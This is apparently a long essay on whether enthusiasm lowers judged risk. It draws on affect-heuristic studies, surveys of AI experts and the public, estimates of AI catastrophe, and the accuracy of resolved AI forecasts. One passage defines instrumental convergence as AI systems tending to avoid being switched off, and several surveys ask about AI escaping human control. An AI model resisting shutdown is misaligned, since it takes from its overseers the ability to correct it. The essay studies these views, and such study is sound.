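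People may call a technology with large dangers low in risk because its benefits are even larger. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, argue that risk ratings are "net" ratings of this kind, with benefits offsetting dangers. They reanalysed average ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities by 175 people. After allowing for expected deaths, harm to future generations and other differences, they found that items that gave people more pleasure got lower risk ratings. A rise of one standard deviation in personal pleasure went with a fall of 0.19 standard deviations in judged risk, and the same rise in economic benefit went with a fall of 0.14.

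Both effects were about twice as large for ratings of dread, which participants had to give "on the level of a gut reaction". This is evidence against a purely calculating account, because it suggests that benefits have more to do with feelings about a hazard than with estimates of its danger. The deadline experiment also counts somewhat against the idea that participants gave net ratings, since people should find it harder to weigh benefits against risks when they have less time.

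An enthusiast who calls a technology low in risk because its benefits outweigh its dangers has not underestimated the dangers, and might give the same probability of an accident as a sceptic. The probability would be lower if the enthusiast's good feeling about the technology made accidents seem unlikely. A ten-point scale from "not at all risky" to "very risky" can't distinguish these two cases, but asking for the number of deaths or the chance of a particular accident might.

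People could also be making a reasonable inference. Engineers and governments have more reason to make a useful technology safe, so someone who learns that a technology is very useful might guess that it is fairly safe. The passages may also have encouraged the reverse inference, from safety to usefulness. Students in the low-risk group read that federal regulators work at every nuclear plant, and some may have concluded that nuclear power must be valuable to justify that effort. Such inferences would lead to the same four predictions as the affect heuristic, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. The failure of the low-benefit prediction counts equally against both.

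A different inference might explain that failure. Societies tend to ban or abandon technologies that are dangerous and useless. Suppose that the four combinations of high or low risk and high or low benefit were equally common at first, and that people then gave up every technology with high risk and low benefit. Among the rest, the correlation between risk and benefit would be +0.5. Someone who knew this, even vaguely, would take low benefit as a sign of low risk, because otherwise the technology would have disappeared. Efendic and colleagues suggest that such knowledge may have offset the effect of feeling in the low-benefit group. But it can't explain the rest of the table, because by the same reasoning, people who learned that a legal technology was very risky should have concluded that it must be very useful, and they concluded the opposite.

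Finucane and colleagues compare their finding to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of a thing leads people to credit it with other good qualities. That impression need not involve much emotion. Efendic and colleagues note that people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. If so, some of the inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit comes from how people interpret the words, and it would appear even among people who have an opinion of a technology but little feeling about it.

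Townsend, Spence and Knowles (2013), in *Investigating the operation of the affect heuristic*, tested whether quick, automatic feelings drive risk and benefit ratings. They gave 149 students the risk and benefit questions under time pressure, along with tests of how fast the students connected nuclear power or climate change with good and bad words. The ratings weren't related to the results of these speed tests, as they should have been if automatic feelings drove them. They were related to the attitudes the students stated openly, which suggests more deliberate judgment. However, the speed tests had a reliability of 0.3 at best, where 1 is perfect. At that level, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.2 or less, so the study can't rule out a moderate influence of automatic feelings.

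The evidence on mood is also unclear. In Efendic and colleagues' American sample, the inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit was stronger among people who said they felt pleasant, whereas an earlier experiment had found that a bad mood strengthened it. The results may differ because few of Efendic and colleagues' participants felt bad, but neither finding settles how feelings affect the link.

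Some people show almost no inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit. In a smaller study of 41 students, Skagerlund and colleagues calculated each student's correlation across the 64 activities and got values from −0.86 to −0.04. The link was weaker among students who did better on a three-question test of resisting an obvious but wrong answer, even after allowing for general intelligence, but with so few students this could easily be chance. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a 1983 study that divided people into types. Some were polarised and saw everything useful as safe, while others saw trade-offs and rated some activities as both very risky and very beneficial. An average correlation hides this difference. Someone who is keen on a technology and thinks in trade-offs need not underrate its dangers.

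### Whether experts are immune

Experts know more about a hazard and have more practice separating its risks from its benefits, so they might rely less on feeling. *Rating the Risks*, a study from the same group of psychologists, appears to support this. It compared experts with League members, students and members of a business and civic club. The experts rated electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the others did, and nuclear power as much less risky. For the 25 hazards with estimates of annual deaths, the experts' ratings followed the deaths closely, and the other groups' ratings only moderately. The experts' ratings also did not depend on qualities such as dread, which strongly predicted the public's ratings.

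This is almost certainly the study that Wright, Bolger and Rowe found when they looked for comparisons with real death rates, and it had only 15 experts. The agreement is also less impressive for nuclear power than for handguns or surgery. Police and hospitals count the victims of handguns and surgery, but the figures for nuclear power came from uncertain technical calculations, so experts who agreed with them were partly agreeing with other experts.

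Dislike wasn't the only reason the public gave nuclear power a high risk rating. Almost 40% of the respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year for nuclear power. An official study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of two million to one against it in any year. Two people who feel the same about a hazard will still disagree about its risk if one rates it by its worst year and the other by its average year.

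Other work suggests that experts do respond to feelings. Slovic, Peters and colleagues describe an experiment on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists deciding whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge the patient. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one, only 21% refused. The risk was identical, but the first wording made people picture violent patients. This shows that an image can sway a specialist's decision, though the experiment didn't involve a technology or its benefits.

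Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic found in 1992 that American toxicologists considered the dose of a cancer-causing chemical, while members of the public tended to think any exposure was dangerous. But toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities did, which suggests that risk judgments depend on employment as well as knowledge.

A later survey of British toxicologists tested the affect heuristic directly. The toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemicals from bad to good, then judged the risk of exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would concern a regulator. Exposure that low should be nearly harmless for any chemical, so liking shouldn't have mattered. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists rated the risk higher for chemicals they had rated as bad, with a typical correlation of about −0.5. Some of this may be reasonable, because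 a toxicologist may call a chemical bad because it is harmful in small amounts. But the pattern was so common that training probably doesn't remove it.

Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed about a thousand American scientists and engineers in the early 1990s and found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal bodies or private laboratories, or as business consultants. People who favour nuclear power may be more likely to take jobs related to it, or working in those jobs may make people favour it more. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, nor can a single survey of AI researchers.

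Experts can expect more benefit from a technology than the public does and still worry more about some of its dangers. In 2007, Dietram Scheufele and colleagues compared surveys of the American public and of American scientists working on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. The scientists were more optimistic about the benefits, but about 30% of them were concerned about health risks, against 20% of the public, and 20% were concerned about new kinds of pollution, against 15%. If higher judged benefit always lowered judged risk, the scientists should have been less worried about both. The scientists knew how little research anyone had done on whether such tiny particles harm the body, while most of the public had barely heard of them.

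## Whether people keen on AI judge it safer

AI experts generally see more benefit and less danger in AI than the public does, which fits the affect heuristic, people's tendency to judge things they like as more beneficial and less risky. But many of the people who expect the most from AI also give the highest probabilities of catastrophe. Liking AI seems to lower people's estimates of its risk, while expecting a lot from it seems to raise them. Few forecasts of AI danger can be checked yet, so there is little evidence about whose estimates are more accurate.

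### How experts and the public rate AI

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands, with 1,110 members of the German public. Each person judged 15 scenarios drawn at random from a set of 71, such as AI creating many jobs, driving cars or regarding humans as a threat. They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how good or bad it would be overall. The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026.

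| Average rating, from −100 to +100 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts' average risk rating was above the neutral point of zero, so they didn't rate AI as safe overall. The groups' risk ratings differed by less than half a step on the six-point scale that participants used.

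The two groups also weighed risk and benefit differently. Benefit counted for about three times as much as risk in the experts' overall ratings (weights of 0.62 and −0.20) and about twice as much in the public's (0.70 and −0.36). This difference explains almost none of the experts' more favourable view of AI, which comes from seeing less risk and much more benefit in the scenarios. Applying the experts' formula to the public's average risk and benefit ratings gives an overall value of about −20, almost exactly what the public gave.

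People who saw more benefit in AI also tended to see less risk. The correlation was −0.64 across members of the public and −0.30 across experts. Both are stronger than the −0.12 that Finucane and colleagues found among students who weren't rushed, but the design probably inflated them. Someone whose 15 scenarios happened to include several disasters would give high risk and low benefit ratings without being more hostile to AI than anyone else.

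Compared with the public, the experts thought AI was much less likely to destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely, but much more likely to favour certain groups of people.

Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 people, partly through their own networks, so the expert sample was not random. It was also not especially senior, since 62 of the 119 experts described themselves as well-informed or as having only basic knowledge. Petrova (2026) notes in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the data date from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a constant subject in the news.

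American surveys from 2024 show a wider gap. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at Pew Research Center found that experts are far more enthusiastic about AI than the public. Among experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm, and a third weren't sure. Most experts (73%) but only 23% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years.

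An AI researcher may be right to expect a personal gain from AI, and a translator may be right to expect a loss. The question about jobs in general tests bias better because both groups were judging the same thing, but nobody can check the answers until the 2040s.

Experts and the public also worry about different things. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the public's top concerns were less about science-fiction catastrophes than about people losing abilities such as creativity and critical thinking. Wiblin, who talks mostly to people in AI, shared those concerns but wouldn't have put them first. An expert who worries about an AI takeover but not about children's schoolwork will look complacent in a survey about everyday harms.

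In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of the LEAP panel, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Experts were also much more likely than the public to think AI would make people better at solving problems (72.7% against 48.6%). But about two thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of superforecasters.

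The superforecasters were the most positive about AI's overall effect, although most of them don't work on AI. They also expected slightly less impact from it than the experts did, averaging 7.89 against 8.06 on the panel's scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Involvement in AI or unusually high expectations of its impact therefore can't explain why they were more hopeful than the experts.

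### People who expect the most and fear the most

In surveys about catastrophe, by contrast, three quarters of the AI Digest respondents, who had very short timelines, put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from HLMI above 10%. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues expected HLMI much later, and only 38% of them put the chance at 10% or more.

The two main groups in the 2022 tournament differed in a similar way. According to Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. The experts' median is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%.

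Whether AI experts look complacent therefore depends on whom they are compared with. The German experts thought AI was less likely to destroy humanity than the public did, while the tournament's AI experts thought extinction was more likely than superforecasters did. Members of the public may also have little idea what number to give. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events.

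Prominent individuals disagree just as widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which range from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Heads of AI companies have given much higher estimates than LeCun, with Amodei at 10–25% and Musk at 10–30%. Musk sells AI and has repeatedly forecast driverless cars too early, so he is an enthusiast by almost any definition, yet he rates the danger as high as many of AI's critics do. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some people meant extinction, others meant a permanent loss of human power, and they had different periods in mind.

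Warnings from inside the companies became stronger in 2026. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). A colleague had just resigned and accused the company of developing AI recklessly. Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development the same month, though he opposes a general pause.

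If working on AI made people overlook its dangers, employees of AI companies should be among the last to give such warnings. A company might benefit from these warnings, because they make its product sound powerful and could lead to rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. That motive fits a chief executive better than an employee who resigns. Hubinger's job is to look for ways AI could go wrong, though, and people who take such jobs were probably worried already. The warnings show that people can work closely on AI and still fear it, but they don't show how common this is among company staff.

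Self-selected groups can give much higher estimates than these. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. Researchers in the 2023 survey averaged 16.2% on a very similar question, with a median of 5%. People who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI catastrophe are more likely to be worried about it. The AI Digest respondents also volunteered, and may have been a milder case of the same selection.

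### How liking and expectation affect risk judgments

A simple product explains much of the conflict between these findings. The chance that powerful AI causes a catastrophe this century equals

P(powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe if it arrives).

People who think powerful AI would be safer can still give a higher overall probability of catastrophe if they also think it is more likely to arrive. Suppose an AI enthusiast sees a 90% chance that powerful AI will arrive by 2100 and a 5% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it did. A sceptic who dislikes AI puts these chances at 10% and 30%. The enthusiast's overall estimate of the risk is 4.5%, and the sceptic's is 3%.

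High expectations of AI raise the first factor. Liking AI should mostly affect the second, if people who like AI find it harder to imagine it going wrong. A study that measures only one of these attitudes, or combines them as "enthusiasm", could find that enthusiasts see more risk, less risk or the same amount.

Different expectations about AGI explain only part of the eightfold gap between domain experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk in the tournament. Domain experts put the probability that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists about 2.2 times as high as superforecasters did. If extinction risk is proportional to the chance of AGI, the experts also thought advanced AI about 3.6 times as dangerous. This estimate is rough, because the two forecasts cover different dates and only five domain experts answered the AGI question.

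The German survey allows a more direct test because it measured both how much people valued the AI scenarios and how likely they thought them. Among the public, people who gave the scenarios higher overall value ratings tended to see less risk in them on average (a correlation of −0.75), while those who thought them more likely tended to see slightly more (+0.21). Among experts, the correlations were −0.42 and +0.14, but with only 119 people the second could be chance.

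People who expect more from AI may also like it more, which would hide part of the link between expecting more and seeing more risk. Adjusting the published correlations for how much people like AI raises the correlation between expectation and risk to 0.36 for the public and 0.37 for the experts. Some of that increase is arithmetic. If two people like AI equally, but one expects more from it and therefore sees more benefit, that person must also see more risk to cancel out the benefit. But the unadjusted correlation for the public is also positive, and it comes from more than a thousand people.

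People's liking for AI and their expectations of it don't change together in any simple way. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner without thinking it more dangerous. Their median date for it moved 13 years closer. Over the same period, Grace and colleagues found that the average probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers had been told to assume that HLMI would exist, so how likely they thought it was couldn't affect their answers about outcomes. They also gave slightly less probability to extremely good outcomes, so they may have become less inclined to expect extremes.

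### What AI researchers expect from advanced AI

In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to extremely bad (such as human extinction). The median probability was 10% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst, and 64% of researchers gave some probability to both. Of the researchers who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

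Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others, and were both more hopeful about AI and more afraid of its worst outcome. They gave a median 15% chance to extremely good outcomes, compared with 10% among those educated in North America. On a separate question, they gave a median 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% among those educated in North America or Europe. This suggests that no single feeling about AI determined both answers.

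Working in a company made little difference to researchers' answers. Those in industry gave slightly more probability to extremely good outcomes than academics did (12.75% versus 10%), but both groups had a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes and 5% for extinction. There is no sign here that financial involvement makes people underestimate danger. But the survey covers only people who publish research, and a company's sales staff or investors might answer differently.

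Using AI tools may have a different effect from researching them. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of registered US voters in which the third who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than the rest. The AI researchers, who knew far more about AI than either group, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. Perhaps people worry less when they find a chatbot helpful and worry more again once they know more, but people who weren't worried may also have been more willing to try AI.

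Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the question may have made their estimates more accurate, or they may have thought about it more because they were worried. Grace and colleagues give both explanations for a similar result and say that the survey data can't distinguish between them.

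Some sceptics reject the survey questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined to take part because many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Asking people for the probability of extinction encourages them to treat it as a serious possibility, and refusals by sceptics like Dietterich would raise the average estimate.

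The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Grace and colleagues put different questions to random groups of researchers. Asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. Asked about human inability to control AI causing the same outcome, 51% did. The second event is included in the first, so it can't be more probable, though the difference is small enough to be chance. These answers are good evidence that most AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, but they aren't precise enough to reliably separate a 5% risk from a 10% one.

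Other surveys, which worded their questions differently, found milder views. In 2022, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% were pessimistic. Most AI researchers seem to like AI and expect good to come of it, but a large minority also take the possibility of disaster seriously.

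### Why experts disagree about the danger

If risk judgments came mainly from feelings, experts who disagree about AI risk should have few specific disagreements about how AI works. Two studies have looked at what these experts disagree about.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

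Many experts may judge AI safe because they haven't met the arguments that it isn't, and enthusiasm might contribute by giving them little reason to look for bad news. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and an expert who found the basic argument unconvincing would have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Field's results fit the finding that researchers who had thought more about AI's impact gave higher estimates of the risk, but existing worry could explain that finding too.

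Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied expert interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break the guests' arguments into premises and label each as a statement of fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then compared the optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where they conflicted.

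Guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about what AI can currently do and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they differed on how quickly AI would improve and whether people could recover from mistakes. LeCun expected AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures appearing as they did for earlier technologies. He thought people's own AI assistants would block manipulative AI the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy argued that controlling a superintelligent system forever would be like writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, with no second chance after a failure.

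So LeCun liking AI more or caring less about the dangers isn't enough to explain their disagreement. But liking AI could affect the causal beliefs themselves. Someone who feels good about AI may find it easier to believe that countermeasures will work, and would then sincerely state that belief as a claim about causes. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their views, and note that people's stated reasons may differ from their private ones. For 76% of the conclusions, the language models also had to infer at least one unstated premise. Speakers left value judgments unstated most often, so an analysis of what people say could easily underestimate the role of feelings.

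Optimists and pessimists used similar mixes of premises when discussing the same topic. Pessimists gave slightly more premises per conclusion, about 5.9 compared with 5.5, perhaps only because they felt more need to justify themselves. It doesn't look as if one group relies on feeling and the other on reasons.

Koçak and colleagues also mention an earlier project in which small groups of experts with opposing views worked together for months and barely moved towards agreement. If the experts disagree about forecasts and causes, as these studies suggest, then events should eventually do more than discussion has to show which side was closer to right.

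### Forecasts of AI danger that have come due

Nearly all the resolved forecasts of AI danger are about what AI could help someone do, because few forecasters have made dated, checkable predictions of actual harm. The AI Digest survey included four questions of the first kind, about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories, and respondents estimated the probability that each rating would rise during 2025.

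| Category | Change in question | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Raised | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Raised | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Raised | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void, since OpenAI removed the category | None |

The average Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. In the biological and chemical category, respondents gave the actual outcome a probability well below 50%. They underestimated how soon OpenAI would raise one of its most serious ratings despite their fears about HLMI, so fearing a distant catastrophe evidently doesn't make people overestimate every earlier danger.

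Epoch AI examined respondents' reasons. Many doubted that AI could help an expert devise a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI's analyst thinks they were right. But the rating could also rise if AI gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated that possibility. Some thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk. That can't explain much of the error, because the same reluctance would have affected the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings, where the median forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

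OpenAI decides its own ratings, so these questions partly tested forecasters' guesses about what the company would do. It might raise a rating early as a precaution, or avoid raising one for commercial reasons. A higher rating also doesn't mean that anyone has been harmed. These three results are therefore limited as forecasts of danger, and may reflect AI's abilities more than how often people will misuse them.

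Epoch AI reports that, in a separate study, people with more relevant knowledge made the same kind of error. Superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks. Superforecasters' usual caution about dramatic change probably contributed to their error. Both groups had also underestimated AI's benchmark scores in the 2022 tournament, so the most likely common cause is that they expected too little from AI in general. People who underestimate a technology's abilities may underestimate its dangers too.

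People who expected more from AI would have come closer on these questions, whether or not they welcomed what they expected, although enthusiasts are usually criticized for expecting too much. That doesn't mean they were right about extinction, which depends on both how powerful AI becomes and whether people can control it.

### Whether accurate forecasters worry more

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction by 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the tournament's better short-run forecasters judged long-run risk differently from the others. The institute scored participants on the 38 questions that had come due, divided them into four equal groups by accuracy, and compared the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

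The result supports neither side, but the test was weak. Differences in accuracy between groups of participants were small enough to be due to chance, and a mostly random score can't correlate strongly with anything. The questions also covered hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so people who expected little change did well on them. People who expected rapid progress did better on the AI questions. A participant who judged AI progress well but expected too much change elsewhere could therefore get an average score.

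On the AI questions alone, domain experts gave the actual results more probability than superforecasters did, which favours the experts, the more worried group. Someone who trusted the two groups equally would average the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% to get a 1.7% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. If the benchmark results count as one surprise that favours the experts by about 3 to 1, that person would give the experts three quarters of the weight and get roughly 2.3%. Even this small increase assumes that being right about benchmarks makes a group more reliable about extinction, and the near-zero correlations give little reason to think so.

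Waiting won't quickly show whose estimate is better either. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, close to Hubinger's estimate, and another gives 0.01%. Both expect ten safe years, the first with 90% probability and the second with 99.99%. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.11 to 1, so after ten safe years an observer who began undecided would be just 53% sure that the second person's estimate was the better one.

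Forecasts of smaller, more frequent harms would separate them faster, if those harms have similar causes. The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-run risk.

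## Ways to correct for enthusiasm, and how they fail

Planners who use AI forecasts can't wait until 2030 to find out who expected too much, so many will want to adjust the forecasts now. They can add a few years to an enthusiast's predicted date, or have people with opposing views work together for weeks. Most of these corrections help only if the forecasts are wrong in the direction the planner expects, and a forecaster's enthusiasm alone isn't enough to tell which way a forecast is wrong.

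### Adding years to an enthusiast's date

A planner who adjusts a forecast for enthusiasm has to decide how many years to add. They could use the gap between enthusiasts' forecasts and those of other forecasters, as AI Impacts did when it estimated that some groups predict human-level AI decades too early. They could also use how many years late similar technologies arrived.

Adding d years to a forecast date brings it closer to the truth only if the forecast was more than d/2 years too early. For example, adding five years to a forecast that was four years early makes it one year late, which is an improvement, but adding five years to one that was two years early makes it three years late. Over many forecasts, the fixed adjustment that minimises the mean squared error is the average number of years by which the forecasts were too early. If they were too late on average, this means subtracting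 years.

Whether a correction for enthusiasm helps depends on the direction of the error, as the 2022 tournament shows. A planner who suspected the domain experts of enthusiasm could have replaced their median forecasts with the superforecasters'.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Outcome | Experts' error | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI wins Olympiad gold | 2030 | 2035 | 2025 | 5 years | 10 years |
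| Cost of a kilogram of green hydrogen in 2024 | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

The correction would have doubled the error in the Olympiad forecast, by moving it to 2035, and nearly halved the error in the carbon capture forecast. Correcting for the planning fallacy would have done no better on the Olympiad. The students in Buehler's study took 1.65 times as long to finish their theses as they had predicted, and multiplying the experts' eight-year forecast by 1.65 also gives 2035.

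A planner might instead discount only forecasts of costs, sales and adoption, where specialists have often been too optimistic. That rule would have improved forecasts for hydrogen, cultured meat and driverless cars. But it would have made the AI Digest respondents' revenue forecast worse, because that forecast was already about half the true figure.

A forecaster's own record is a better basis for discounting their forecasts, but the record must be long to give a reliable number. If a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of six years, the average of nine past errors has a standard error of 6/√9 = 2 years. An average error of three years could then easily reflect a true bias of one year or five. The uncertainty is larger if all nine forecasts depended on the same development, such as the sudden improvement of language models.

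### Recruiting people who know about more than the technology

An organiser can change who makes the forecasts instead of adjusting them. Tichy's top-rated experts were the most optimistic about their own topics. *Past speculations of the future* lists the right mix of experience among the conditions for a useful expert survey.

One proposal is to combine the judgments of technical experts, over several rounds, with those of people who study public policy and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on the policy, economic and social factors that could shape a technology gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help.

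The wider ranges are encouraging, because experts' ranges for technology costs and performance are often too narrow. But widening a range that is already well calibrated makes it underconfident. In the AI Digest survey, widening would have helped the revenue ranges, which missed the actual outcome too often, but not the benchmark ranges, which were already about right. If the briefings mostly describe obstacles, they might also shift the middle of the range, which would in effect discount the forecast.

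Combining many people's answers is better supported. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, forecasts of 2020 and 2030 for something that happens in 2025 average to the right year. Averaging fails when everyone errs in the same direction. Both groups' dates for Olympiad gold were too late, so no weighted average of them could have reached 2025. Their simple average, the middle of 2032, is worse than the domain experts' date alone.

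Reputation is a poor guide to whom to recruit. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts' opinions of one another were consistent, but the resulting rankings predicted actual performance poorly. Burgman and colleagues recommend broadly defined expert groups. A panel can be too broad, though, because the tournament's sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

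The way a mixed panel is run also affects its estimates. Winkler and Moser list framing and anchoring (sticking too close to the first number one sees) among the biases in panellists' first estimates, and belief perseverance (reluctance to drop an opinion) among those in later rounds. Adoption specialists who see the engineers' date before writing down their own may just adjust it a little. An organiser who collects private estimates first at least learns how far apart the two groups were.

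### Extending the trend

A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from how similar cases turned out or where the trend has been heading. The Good Judgment Project trained its forecasters to do this. It looks like a good remedy for enthusiasm because the starting point doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the technology.

Simple rules have often matched or beaten human forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat rules that predicted no change or a continuation of the current trend. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* describes Tetlock's earlier study of 284 experts who made 28,000 predictions about politics. The average expert did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same.

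Such rules did well in the 2022 tournament partly because many of its questions were about unlikely events and slowly changing quantities. Suppose there are 31 questions about unlikely events, and one of the events happens. A rule that gives every event a 0% chance has an average Brier score of 1/31, or 0.032. A forecaster who gives every event a 10% chance scores 0.01 on the 30 that didn't happen and 0.81 on the one that did, for an average of 0.036. The rule gets the better, lower score even though it gave no chance to the event that a planner would most have wanted to know about.

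Organisers can make such rules less successful by asking harder questions. According to AI Impacts, the US government tournament that the Good Judgment Project won used questions for which a reasonable answer was a probability between 10% and 90%.

Extending a trend fails when growth changes pace, as the growth of AI companies' revenue did in 2025. It also fails when a score has a ceiling. Epoch AI calculated that the highest possible score on RE-Bench was about 1.82, yet some respondents forecast higher scores, apparently without considering the limit. People extending the same trend can also start from different figures. Some SWE-bench Verified forecasters started from 55% and others from 72%, because the organisers updated the score while the survey was open.

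Ignoring the trend can be worse. Epoch AI thinks forecasts on Cybench were low partly because respondents cited the test's difficulty instead of extending its past scores.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* tested both approaches on energy technologies, using forecasts as if from various past years and checking them against costs in 2019. The models' middle estimates were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and their ranges captured those costs better. But both approaches underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The correction that worked best here made forecasts more optimistic, while a critic of enthusiasts would have wanted them to be less optimistic.

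*Forecasting by Extrapolation*, a review of 25 years of research, concluded that sophisticated techniques had brought a negligible gain in accuracy, and recommended simple methods and combining forecasts. But one simple method, Excel's trend line, was the least accurate of about two dozen in a series of forecasting competitions that Morlidge (2014) summarises.

New technologies have no trend to extend, so Sievert and colleagues (2024) ask experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, rather than to make a forecast. Analysts then use the ratings to find the experience rates of similar past technologies, the percentage by which costs fell each time total production doubled. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* explains the method. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected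 cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with the actual costs.

One correction is to ask enthusiasts only questions they are well placed to answer, which seems better than asking them for a date and then distrusting it. But this method requires comparable technologies with known histories, and AGI has no obvious equivalents.

### Scores, records and prizes

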